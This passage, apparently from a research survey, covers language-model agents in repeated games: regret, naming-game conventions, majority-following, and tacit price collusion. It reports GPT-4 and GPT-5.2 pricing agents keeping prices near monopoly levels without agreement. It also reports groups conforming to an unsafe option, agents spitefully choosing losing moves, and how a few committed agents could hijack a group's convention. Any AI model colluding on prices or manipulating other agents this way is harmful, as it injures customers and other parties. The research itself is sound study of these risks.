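Here ℓ<sub>t</sub>(a) is the loss from action a in round t, and ℓ<sub>t</sub>(π<sub>t</sub>) is the expected loss under the agent's chosen probabilities. If an agent loses 42 points over ten rounds, when always choosing A would have lost 38 and always choosing B would have lost 55, its regret is 42 − 38 = 4. An agent has "no regret" if its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

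A classical result is that if all players have no regret, their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no player would have done better by sticking to one action throughout. This applies to any pair of such learners, whether they learn by updating weights or by reading, and they don't have to know each other's goals.

Park and colleagues tested GPT-4 and several other models of that period. They put the full history of losses in the prompt and asked for a probability for each action in the next round, without explaining how to use the history or mentioning regret. In the repeated games, each agent received only a record of what each of its own actions would have earned against the others' strategies, not the table of payoffs. The models played six well-known types of two-player game, 20 times each, and 100 randomly generated games with three or four players.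 In most cases their regret grew slowly enough to count as no regret, and it was often lower than that of two standard algorithms designed to keep regret low.

The models did fail when the losses became harder to predict. GPT-4 did well when the better action alternated every round, because it spotted the pattern. After the researchers added noise to a similar sequence, they could no longer rule out that GPT-4's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. They also couldn't rule this out against an adversary that saw GPT-4's probabilities and then assigned a loss of 10 to the more likely action and 0 to the other. That adversary had more information than an ordinary opponent, which doesn't see a player's probabilities before choosing.

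The form of the history also mattered. In a sequence that alternated for a while and then stopped, GPT-4 did very well when the prompt listed every past loss, but much worse than the standard algorithms when the prompt gave only the total for each action. The two prompts differed only in U, in the notation used earlier. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) varies the form of the history in traffic-routing games, for example by including or leaving out the other agents' actions.

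Later work is divided on how well models adapt. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) replaced the opponent's strategy in the middle of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models detected the change and adjusted their play, but more slowly than people did. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) calls regret minimisation, exploration and adaptation unsolved for current models, but notes that additional training to reduce regret has helped.

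*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves a more hopeful result about agents that infer the other players' strategies from the history, draw one plausible strategy at random from what they have inferred, and plan a response to it. Under certain conditions, and without any training along the way, the play of such agents eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. One condition is that each agent's initial beliefs give some weight to what the others will really do. Another excludes games such as rock–paper–scissors.

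Kang then tested copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, in five repeated games. He compared the model on its own with two procedures built around it. One predicted the opponent's next move and chose the best reply, and the other used the longer planning method from the proof. The results agreed with the theory that one-step prediction can find an equilibrium of a single round but generally can't sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards. The guarantee thus applies to a model with a particular procedure built around it, and a model with a plain prompt may not behave that way. In reviewing earlier experiments, Kang found that cooperation between language models often collapsed after minor changes to the prompt or the opponent.

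### Ruling out shared training

*Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that copies of Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large received smaller penalties as a repeated prisoner's dilemma went on, and interprets this as a sign of growing mutual cooperation. The copies may have been responding to one another. But their training text probably included many discussions of this game, most of which explain that cooperation is beneficial when the players will meet again. Each copy could have followed that advice without responding to its partner.

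Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, use this shared-training explanation to challenge an experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues, in which groups of agents agreed on a name after many paired meetings. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what to do after a successful round and how it would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge on one option. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the agents may simply have reproduced published findings. They think disguising the game with unusual symbols would not rule this out, because the structure would still be recognisable. They would be more convinced by a game that no model has seen in training, but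 such a game is hard to invent.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argue that recognising the game doesn't tell an agent which name will win, because every name earns the same reward. They also asked the models whether they were playing with one partner or a whole population. The models always answered one partner, so they were evidently not acting out what they had read about populations.

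Barrie and Törnberg may be right that training supplies the agents' rule, but the reply is right that the outcome depends on their interaction. The two-name example specifies the whole rule in advance, as training might, and the agents still have to read each other's choices to agree. Training can explain why an agent repeats a successful name, but not why one pair of copies ends with "total" and an identical pair ends with "sum". If every pair ends with "total", however, the models may just prefer that word, and the experiment needs controls.

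The simplest control is a stateless baseline. Any agreement that remains without memory comes from the weights and the instructions, and it can be high. If each agent independently chooses "total" 90% of the time, they agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of rounds, so a group with memory that agrees 85% of the time is only 3 percentage points above the baseline. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) made this type of comparison in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using a "reflex" agent without memory and a "cumulative" one whose context grew throughout the game.

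An agent may also change over 100 rounds merely because its context is getting longer. To detect this, an experimenter can run isolated agents for the same number of rounds, each with its own memory but no partner, and compare their outputs with those of the agents that interacted. If both groups' outputs changed in the same direction, the interaction was not the cause.

Neither control separates mutual from one-sided adaptation. An experimenter can do so by recording one agent's moves and replaying them to another agent in a new game. The live agent can adapt to the recorded moves, which stay the same whatever it does. In the two-name example with s = 0.97, a live agent would match a recording of an already settled partner after about one round, compared with 17 rounds for two live agents. The difference is due to the partner's responses. Programmed opponents are a common substitute for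 recordings. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) had six language models play 50-round games of rock-paper-scissors against themselves, one another and two simple programs. But those programs chose their moves according to whether they had just won or lost, so the models' play still affected them.

Shuffling histories tests whether an agent responds to its particular partner. The experimenter gives each agent a history of the right length and format but replaces the partner's moves with moves from a different game. Coordination should then drop to the level of the stateless baseline. If it doesn't, the agents were not using their partners' moves.

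Experimenters can also pair models from different developers. Agreement between them can't result from identical weights, but the models may have learned from much the same text, so this control is weak on its own.

### Looking for coordination in a group's behaviour

The controls above require new runs, but Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed tests for coordination that use the record of what a group has already done. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the sum of their guesses had to equal a hidden target. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know how many others were playing or what the others had guessed.

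Identical agents do badly at this. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 127. If they all guess 12, the total is 120, and if they all go up to 13, it is 130. Like the two agents that kept swapping names, they will keep overshooting and undershooting unless some change their guesses while others keep theirs.

Riedl's tests rely on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) explain how to divide it into three kinds. Two agents' guesses can give the same information about what will happen next (redundancy), each can give information the other doesn't (unique information), or they can give information only when taken together (synergy). For example, suppose a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is on. Knowing the position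 of one switch doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is lit, but knowing both positions is enough to be certain, so all of the information is synergy.

One of Riedl's tests computes this synergy for every pair of agents, using their present guesses to predict their next ones. Another applies to the whole group:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

V is the group's total error, X<sub>k</sub> is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is mutual information. A positive S means that the group's present error predicts its next error better than the agents' guesses do, even when the information from each guess is added up. The measure can miss synergy when the agents' information overlaps, because the sum then counts the overlap more than once.

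Riedl scrambled the records to estimate how much apparent synergy would arise by chance. He swapped guesses among agents within a round, which destroys any lasting roles, and shifted or reordered the rounds, which disrupts the timing between agents. He also built a baseline from simple programs that narrowed their guesses by the same fixed procedure without coordinating.

The experiment had 200 groups in each of three conditions. The first gave agents plain instructions, the second added a persona with a name, job and personality for each agent, and the third also told agents to consider what others might guess. All three used the same weights. Most entries in the table are p-values, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no synergy.

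| | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-group test, trends over time removed | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Pairwise test with finer categories, trends removed | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Pairwise test with finer categories, compared with the uncoordinated baseline | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

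The last two rows use the same guesses but give opposite results. Riedl considers the uncoordinated baseline stricter, since it removes whatever agents would do by following the feedback independently, and he attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. His reading is reasonable, but a p-value of 0.025 is modest support in a study that runs so many tests. The whole-group result also depends on pooling the groups. Tested individually, only about 3.5% of them had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance.

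The evidence was stronger that telling agents to think about others changed how the groups behaved. In that condition alone, the current guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error better than scrambled data would (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁴). Most of this effect came from pairs of agents moving in alignment. These groups did not succeed significantly more often than groups in the other conditions. Across all groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better.

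These are statistical patterns, and Riedl claims no causal direction beyond the order of events. An agent could influence the others only through the words "too high" or "too low", so even a clear result would show much looser coupling than exists between agents that read each other's messages.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, solved the task in at most 14% of its groups, and most groups swung back and forth without end. Groups of Qwen3 succeeded far more often, but some agents got stuck in their own reasoning once the feedback seemed inconsistent. An agent would note that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, reread the instructions and start again. Sometimes it considered that the others might have changed their guesses, but in one case it decided to assume that those guesses were constant. Riedl made these runs more reliable by adding a line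 to the prompt that told agents to repeat their last guess if they found themselves reconsidering more than once.

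## Shared conventions in groups of agents

A convention is an arbitrary choice that members of a group keep making because the others make it, such as driving on the left. Two agents can settle on a common name because each repeatedly meets the same partner. Agreement is harder in a larger group that meets in changing pairs, because one pair may settle on "total" while another settles on "sum", and no agent is responsible for reconciling them.

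Researchers have studied this problem since the 1990s with a model called the naming game. In its standard form, each member of a group keeps a list of names for some object. In every interaction, a speaker picks a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer has that name, both delete all their other names; otherwise, the hearer adds it to its list. Simple programs that follow these rules end up sharing one name, although each rule applies only to a speaker and a hearer. People have also settled on shared names in laboratory versions of the game.

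### The naming game with language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced the simple programs with language models. In their standard setup, 24 agents running on copies of one model had ten single-letter names to choose from. At each step, the software picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter without seeing the other's. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

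Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions, with its own choice, its partner's choice and the points it received. The software shuffled the available letters every time, so agents couldn't match by taking the first one on the list. The prompt described a 100-round game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and did not mention a group or a change of partner. An agent's memory could therefore contain the choices of five different agents, all labelled "Player 2". Agents had an incentive to match their current partner, but none to seek agreement across the group.

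Ashery and colleagues tested the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and all the groups agreed on a letter. Several letters were about equally common at first, then one quickly displaced the rest. The study measured time in population rounds, which adjust for group size. With three of the models, a single letter had taken over by round 15, while Llama 2, the oldest, needed longer. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents reached consensus in about as many population rounds as the small groups. Groups that could choose from all 26 letters also reached consensus.

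The groups converged even though some agents played as if their partners were opponents. Ashery and colleagues report that these agents deliberately chose a letter that would lose them points because their partner would lose points too.

### How a group acquires a preference

The ten letters were interchangeable, so each should have won about equally often, but some won much more often than others. A bias in the model toward certain letters could explain this. Agents did show such a bias when they could choose from the whole alphabet. With an empty memory, they overwhelmingly picked A, and their groups converged on A.

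To look for a preference without this cause, Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to two letters, Q and M, and sampled each model's first choice thousands of times. None of the four models showed a statistically significant preference. They then ran 40 groups with each model. All the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 groups settled on M, as did 36 of the Llama 2 groups. If anything, the Llama 3 agents had favored Q at the start, choosing M 48.7% of the time.

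The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups chose M 26 times and Q 14 times. A fair coin tossed 40 times would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. For another pair of letters, F and J, the Llama 3 groups split 24 to 16, which could easily be chance. A collective preference can thus arise without an individual one, but its strength depends on the model and the names.

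Ashery and colleagues traced the preference in Llama 3.1 by measuring what a single agent did after each possible history. After one interaction, an agent that had matched its partner kept the same letter 99.4% of the time, and an agent that had not matched switched 97.3% of the time. Overall, the agents still chose the two letters about equally in their second interaction, picking M 48.7% of the time.

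The difference appeared in the third. The table gives the probability that an agent kept the letter it had just used, for the eight most likely histories.

| First two interactions | Last used Q | Last used M |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, then matched | 0.989 | 0.999 |
| Failed, then matched | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Matched, then failed | 0.064 | 0.159 |
| Failed, then failed | 0.152 | 0.549 |

The two histories in each row are the same except that Q and M are swapped. An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same number in both columns, but the number for M is higher in every row. The gap is widest after two failures, when the agent abandons Q with probability 0.848 and M with probability 0.451.

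Suppose two agents start with different letters, fail, both switch, and fail again. One last used M and the other Q. If they meet once more, both choose M with probability 0.549 × 0.848, or about 47%, and both choose Q with probability 0.451 × 0.152, or about 7%. The second failure makes a match much more likely, because after only one failure they would almost certainly swap letters. It also makes M nearly seven times as likely as Q to be the letter they match on.

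The agents chose M 56.3% of the time in their third interaction, averaged over the eight histories. From then on, an agent was more likely to meet a partner that chose M than one that chose Q, and so more likely to succeed with M and keep using it. In simulations of the original naming game with simple programs, even a small built-in bias towards one of two names led the whole group to adopt that name. The language models had no such bias at the start, but developed one as soon as they had a history to respond to.

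"Unbiased" here describes an agent with an empty memory. The unequal treatment of Q and M is a property of the frozen weights, and a tester can find it by giving artificial histories to one isolated agent. Ashery and colleagues did this for every possible history of five interactions with two letters. Each interaction has four possible results, so there are 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 histories. The resulting table is the agent's complete policy for this game, and its entries stayed the same in every run.

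Even with this table, one can't predict which letter will win without knowing how often each history occurs, which depends on what the other agents do. If every history is equally common, the table for Llama 3.1 early in the game favors Q, yet the groups converged on M. A developer would learn more by testing one agent with a representative set of memories than with an empty memory, but which memories are representative depends on the group.

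Ashery and colleagues also varied the prompt and replaced the letters with random six-character strings, chosen so that agents had no initial preference between them. Groups still developed a preference. The researchers then tested a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. With one pair of random strings, its agents chose one string 50.6% of the time at first and 63.0% in the second interaction, so instruction tuning isn't necessary for the effect.

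### Committed minorities

A minority of agents that refuse to follow a group's established convention may be able to replace it. In theoretical models of the naming game, the minority must make up between 10% and 40% of the group, and in an experiment with people the threshold was about 25%. Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter, then introduced committed agents that always chose the other. The whole group adopted the new letter if there were enough committed agents, and otherwise stayed in a mixed state.

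| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With all three Llama models, M was harder to displace than Q, as the earlier runs suggested. Comparisons between models are less reliable. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions, and the researchers ran each of those tests three times instead of ten. For the other models, a change of convention counted only if it happened within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed with more time.

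The zero for Llama 3.1 means that the group abandoned Q without any committed agents, whereas a consensus on M survived with minor fluctuations. The model's choices in the third interaction suggest how a group can abandon Q. An agent that had matched on Q twice still chose M about 1% of the time, and one that had matched on Q and then met an M switched to M 94% of the time. One stray M can therefore lead to another, and the same kind of chain reaction may have occurred in these groups, where agents had longer histories.

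Committed agents can change a group's convention without access to the other agents' weights, by repeatedly producing the same output, which enters the others' memories. In the most fragile case, one committed agent in a group of 48 was enough. An attacker could exploit this, and a developer could use it to repair a bad convention, but either would first have to learn how firmly the group holds its current one.

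### What recall from training can explain

Barrie and Törnberg suspect that the models are imitating coordination games described in their training data. They also object that the program includes the naming game's usual rule, under which two agents that match on a name drop all other names from their lists. This makes another match on that name more likely, so they consider it trivial that agents keep using it.

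Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the rule is a standard part of the game, and that the puzzle is how pairs that have agreed on different names end up with the same one, not how each pair agrees. The measured probabilities support them. Llama 3.1 agents kept a successful letter 99.4% of the time, so they could still choose the other letter, and after a single later mismatch they usually dropped the successful one.

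Those probabilities are also relevant to the objection that the models rely on recall. Barrie and Törnberg print one of GPT-4.1's answers about the game in full. In it, the model recommends repeating a successful choice and predicts that rational players will "lock in" to their first success and stay there.

Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that a group that followed this advice strictly would never reach consensus, because agents locked into different letters would keep failing whenever they met. The Llama 3.1 agents did not follow it. After a success and then a failure, they gave up Q 94% of the time and M 84% of the time.

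Training could still have supplied the rule the agents did follow, which was roughly to repeat a success and copy the partner after a failure, since anyone who has read about coordination could suggest it. If every agent has this rule, the group's convergence is not very surprising, and convergence alone is poor evidence that language models form norms as people do. This is Barrie and Törnberg's main concern, because they are criticising the use of language models to simulate human societies. They add that studies of people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

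Recall of published research explains the collective preference much less well. The preference for M over Q isn't in any textbook, and its strength differs from model to model. It comes from the weights, as all of a model's habits do, but it isn't a remembered research finding. Recall also doesn't easily explain the effect of committed minorities. A model that reproduced the published experiments should give way to a minority of about 25%, but the measured thresholds range from zero to 67%. Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that agents reciting the best strategy would keep the established name, so groups of them would not yield to a minority. Nor would such groups leave a consensus unprompted, as the Llama 3.1 groups did.

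### Agreement without any memory

Each agent in the naming game had a private memory of five interactions. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) ran groups of agents with no such memory. A later version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

Half the agents in each group began with the opinion "k" and half with "z"; both were meaningless. The software then repeatedly picked an agent at random and gave it a list of all the other agents, showing each one's current opinion beside a random name. The prompt called the other agents its friends and asked which opinion it wanted to support. It didn't mention a reward, a need to agree, or the agent's own current opinion.

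De Marzo and colleagues described the state of a group by the difference between the two camps, and then measured how often an agent chose the first opinion at each value of that difference:

$$m = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N}, \qquad P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\bigr]$$

Here N is the size of the group, N<sub>+</sub> and N<sub>−</sub> are the numbers of agents with the first and second opinion, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent tends to follow the majority. In groups of 50, the formula fitted nine of the ten models they tested, each with its own β. The exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, slightly favored the minority opinion when the majority was small.

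Suppose 30 agents in a group of 50 support k and 20 support z, so m is 0.2. An agent with β = 0 ignores the others and chooses k half the time. An agent with β = 1 chooses k 60% of the time, almost exactly k's share of the group, and one with β = 4 chooses it 83% of the time. An agent therefore tends to enlarge a small majority if its β is above 1 and to shrink it if its β is below 1, so a chance lead can grow into a convention only when β is above 1.

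The same formula appears in the Curie–Weiss model, one of the simplest models of a ferromagnet such as iron. The model treats the metal as many tiny magnets, called spins, that each point up or down. Each spin tends to align with the average of all the others, and heat disturbs the alignment. In the magnet, m is the average direction of the spins, P(m) is the probability that a spin points up, and β corresponds to the inverse of the temperature. A hot magnet has no overall direction. When it cools past a critical temperature, most of the spins come to point the same way, either up or down at random.

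The group's average opinion settles where it reproduces itself:

$$m^* = \tanh(\beta m^*)$$

If β is 1 or less, the only solution is m\* = 0, an evenly split group. If β is greater than 1, the even split becomes unstable and two new solutions appear, each with a majority for one opinion. The likeness between a group of language models and a magnet is purely mathematical, but it is useful because physicists have already worked out how such systems behave.

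Complete agreement takes a stronger majority force than a mere majority does. If everyone else agrees, the formula gives an agent a chance of 1/(1 + e<sup>2β</sup>) of dissenting, or roughly e<sup>−2β</sup>. In a group of N agents there will be about N × e<sup>−2β</sup> dissenters at any time, and that number is below one only if

$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2} \ln N$$

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from a fuller analysis of the fluctuations. The threshold is about 2 for a group of 50 and 3.5 for a group of 1,000. Above it, the time a group needs to agree grows only with the logarithm of its size, but below it the time grows exponentially, so a large group will in practice never agree completely.

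In 20 simulations with 50 agents, groups of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo always reached complete agreement by the time each agent had chosen ten times on average, while groups of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. A shared preference for one of the letters used as labels can't explain the agreement, because the researchers randomly swapped the two labels during each run. However, when the opinions were "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" too strongly for the swapping to cancel the preference.

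The agents in these groups remembered nothing from one choice to the next, but the list of current opinions served as a memory for the group. An agent's choice changed one entry in the list, the next agent read the changed list, and eventually the first agent read a list that its own earlier choice had influenced.

De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no private memories, so wiping such memories, which kept the "total" and "sum" pair at chance agreement, would have no effect on them. An experimenter would have to restore the list to reset such a group, or stop showing the list to the agents to prevent them from adapting to one another.

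### How large a group can agree

For most models, the majority force weakened as the group grew, while the threshold for complete agreement rose. De Marzo and colleagues took the group size at which the two meet as the largest that can agree in a reasonable time. They estimated it at about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested, so its limit is unknown. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), a news report on the published version, gives the same figures.

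In one simulation, a group of 150 Llama 3 agents failed to agree, so the software split it into two groups by opinion and had each group start again. The large groups kept splitting, but the small ones did not, including one of 25 agents that agreed quickly.

The estimates are rough because the researchers timed most group sizes in only five runs, and GPT-4 Turbo at 1,000 agents in only one. They compare the limits with the limit of 150 to 300 people for informal human groups, but Öz notes that the human limit is disputed, and people don't hold their groups together by reading a list of everyone's current choice.

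A more serious reason not to treat such a limit as a fixed property of a model is that 200 Llama 3 agents reached consensus in the naming game, although Llama 3's estimated limit here is 30 agents. The naming game offered points for matching and gave each agent a memory. Each agent also read only about five interactions, however large the group was, while an agent in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment had to find a narrow majority in a list that could have hundreds of entries.

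In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) tested whether the list caused majority force to decline with group size. He repeated the measurement with six models and the original prompt, and GPT-4o's majority force again declined. The decline disappeared when he added one sentence stating how many agents supported each opinion.

De Marzo and colleagues had found that the models' ability to count such lists hardly changed with length, and they attributed the decline to the social question in the prompt. The two findings may be compatible, since GPT-4o also did well on long lists when Itkin asked only which opinion was more common. It may be able to find the majority when asked for it, but fail to work it out when asked which opinion it wants to support. In either case, a designer could remove the limit with one line of text, or perhaps impose a limit by withholding the totals.

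Newer models seem to have less trouble with long lists. In Itkin's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even small majorities almost perfectly at every group size, and he concludes that they have no size limit. He draws the same conclusion about a DeepSeek model whose majority force, β, stayed at about 1.9. However, he checks only whether β stays above 1, which is enough for a lasting majority but not for complete agreement. By De Marzo and colleagues' stricter threshold, a constant β of 1.9 allows complete agreement only up to about 45 agents. In a larger group, only about 97% of agents would share an opinion at any given time. The difference in thresholds also helps explain why Itkin's limit for GPT-4o, about 900, is so much higher than De Marzo and colleagues' limit.

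*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the majority force of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini stayed the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, so the decline in the older models isn't a general law. The naming-game figures may not carry over to newer models either, because they come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and the minority needed to displace a convention differed greatly even between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

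The opinions in this later work were not all neutral, so the model also needs a number h for the agents' own preference between them. The simplest version adds h to βm inside the formula. Suppose β is 3 and h is 0.5 in favour of the safer of two options. An agent that sees an evenly divided group then picks the safe option 73% of the time. If it sees that all the others picked the unsafe one, it picks the safe option less than 1% of the time. Once a group of such agents settles on the unsafe option, it will stay there for a very long time, even though each member would favour the safe option if the others were evenly divided. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* found that h tended to shrink as groups grew, which would make large groups at least as prone to this as small ones.

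## High prices without agreement in simulated markets

A group of agents can settle on one name for something without anyone losing, but when sellers settle on a high price, their customers pay for it. Economists call it tacit collusion when prices stay above the competitive level without any agreement or direct communication between the sellers. Sellers that can see one another's prices don't need to talk to keep them high, and a pricing agent often has its rivals' past prices in its context.

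### Competitive and monopoly prices

Much of the research uses a simulated market that Emilio Calvano and colleagues had earlier used to study simpler pricing programs. All sellers choose their prices at the same time, which economists call Bertrand competition, and then do so again in the next round. With prices p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, seller i sells

$$q_i = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

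units. Here a is the quality of the products, a<sub>0</sub> is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how different the products seem to buyers. With a small μ, buyers switch readily to the cheaper seller. The usual values are a = 2, a<sub>0</sub> = 0 and μ = 0.25, and each unit costs 1 to make.

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, so neither seller can gain by changing only its own price. For two sellers it is 1.47, and each earns about 22.3 per round. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge, is 1.92, and each firm then earns 33.75.

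The monopoly price is tempting to undercut. If both sellers charge 1.92 and one cuts its price to 1.66, the formula gives it about 62 sales instead of 36, and its profit rises to about 41 while its rival's falls to about 20. In a single round the cut pays, and the rival has the same temptation. But in a repeated market the rival can respond. Suppose it answers any cut by charging 1.47 from then on. The first seller then earns 41 once and 22.3 in every later round. If it values each round's profit at δ times the profit of the round before, it does better to keep the high price when

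$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi_{cut} - \pi_{high}}{\pi_{cut} - \pi_{comp}} = \frac{41.1 - 33.75}{41.1 - 22.3} \approx 0.39$$

where the three profits are those from undercutting, from sharing the high price and from competing. Even a fairly impatient seller can therefore find the monopoly price worth keeping, as long as it expects retaliation. A high price that nobody would defend in this way may only be a mistake that a rival hasn't yet exploited.

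### Two copies of GPT-4 as competitors

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two firms its own GPT-4 agent and ran the market for 300 rounds. They collected their main data in December 2023 and January 2024, and revised the paper in August 2026. They prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit and gave it the unit cost and a price that no customer would exceed, but no demand formula. They did not tell it that the rival was a program, or suggest that it collude or retaliate.

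Each agent's context listed its own prices, sales and profits over the last 100 rounds, along with its rival's prices. The agent also kept two private files as memory, one for plans and one for insights, which it rewrote every round and read in the next. In a test with a single seller, the agent settled on the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it had both files, but in only six when the software erased them after each round.

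The agents could affect each other only through prices and the resulting sales. Nothing could pass between them through the model's weights, because OpenAI had already trained the model, and Fish and colleagues note that their queries were excluded from training.

The experiment compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. The profit prompt told agents to explore different strategies but to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The sales prompt allowed risky or aggressive experiments and reminded agents that a seller with the lower price usually sells more. Over the last 50 rounds, prices and profits exceeded the competitive level with both prompts. The profit prompt led to much higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to total profits close to a monopoly's.

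The reminder about sales added no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether undercutting usually sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes in all 20 samples. The wording changed how the agents used that fact. A merchant who writes such a prompt may not know that it affects collusion.

The researchers also tried a version of the sales prompt in which they told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. Impatience should make undercutting more attractive, but the average price didn't change. The agents mentioned price wars in their plans more often than before, possibly because the instruction drew their attention to the future even though it was meant to make them care less about it.

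| | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, sales prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, sales prompt with a preference for earlier profits | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 |

In the most recent test, in February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, using 21 runs and high reasoning effort. The average price was about 70% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. The median price, 1.72, was below the average price, and the median profit, 29.2, was above the average profit, so a few runs probably ended with prices so high that they reduced the sellers' profits. The effect persisted after two years of progress in language models. The repeat did not include the sales prompt, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive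 to wording as GPT-4 was.

### Retaliation and implanted plans

To look for rewards and punishments, Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round:

$$p_{own}^{\,t} = k + g\, p_{own}^{\,t-1} + r\, p_{rival}^{\,t-1} + \text{error}$$

The constant k differs for each firm and run, so a firm that always charges high prices has a high k rather than a high r. With the profit prompt, g was 0.484 and r was 0.103, so if the rival cut its price by 10 cents, the agent's next price was about 1 cent lower on average, and about half of that effect remained a round later. With the sales prompt, g was 0.280 and r was 0.022, which was barely distinguishable from zero.

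A scheme of reward and punishment would produce this pattern, which was stronger with the prompt that led to higher prices. But the punishments were mild. If both sellers charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single round, it gains about 2.8 in profit by the demand formula. The rival's later price cuts, at the rate estimated for the profit prompt, cost it only about 1.1. Retaliation this mild would not deter a seller that calculated correctly. Some punishments may have been severe but too rare to show in the averages, or the agents may have kept prices high because they expected worse retaliation than they would have received.

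Their written plans suggest that such expectations played a part. Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and a comparison of meanings classed 221 of these as closer to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt. But a model can write a plan that doesn't affect its actions, so Fish and colleagues devised a test they call implantation. They reset a run to an early round, replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence from another run, and had the model set the price again with the same weights, instructions and market history.

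Three sentences about avoiding a price war, tried in rounds 2 to 13 of every run, produced 3,024 new prices that were on average 0.039 higher than the originals. Four sentences about undercutting the competitor produced 4,032 prices that were on average 0.038 lower. The researchers also erased the insights file each time so that it couldn't contradict the new plan, but this can't explain why prices rose with one type of sentence and fell with the other.

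The effect was larger when the implanted sentence went against the agent's usual plans. A warning about price wars raised prices by 0.058 with the sales prompt and 0.020 with the profit prompt. A plan to undercut lowered prices by 0.025 with the sales prompt and 0.050 with the profit prompt.

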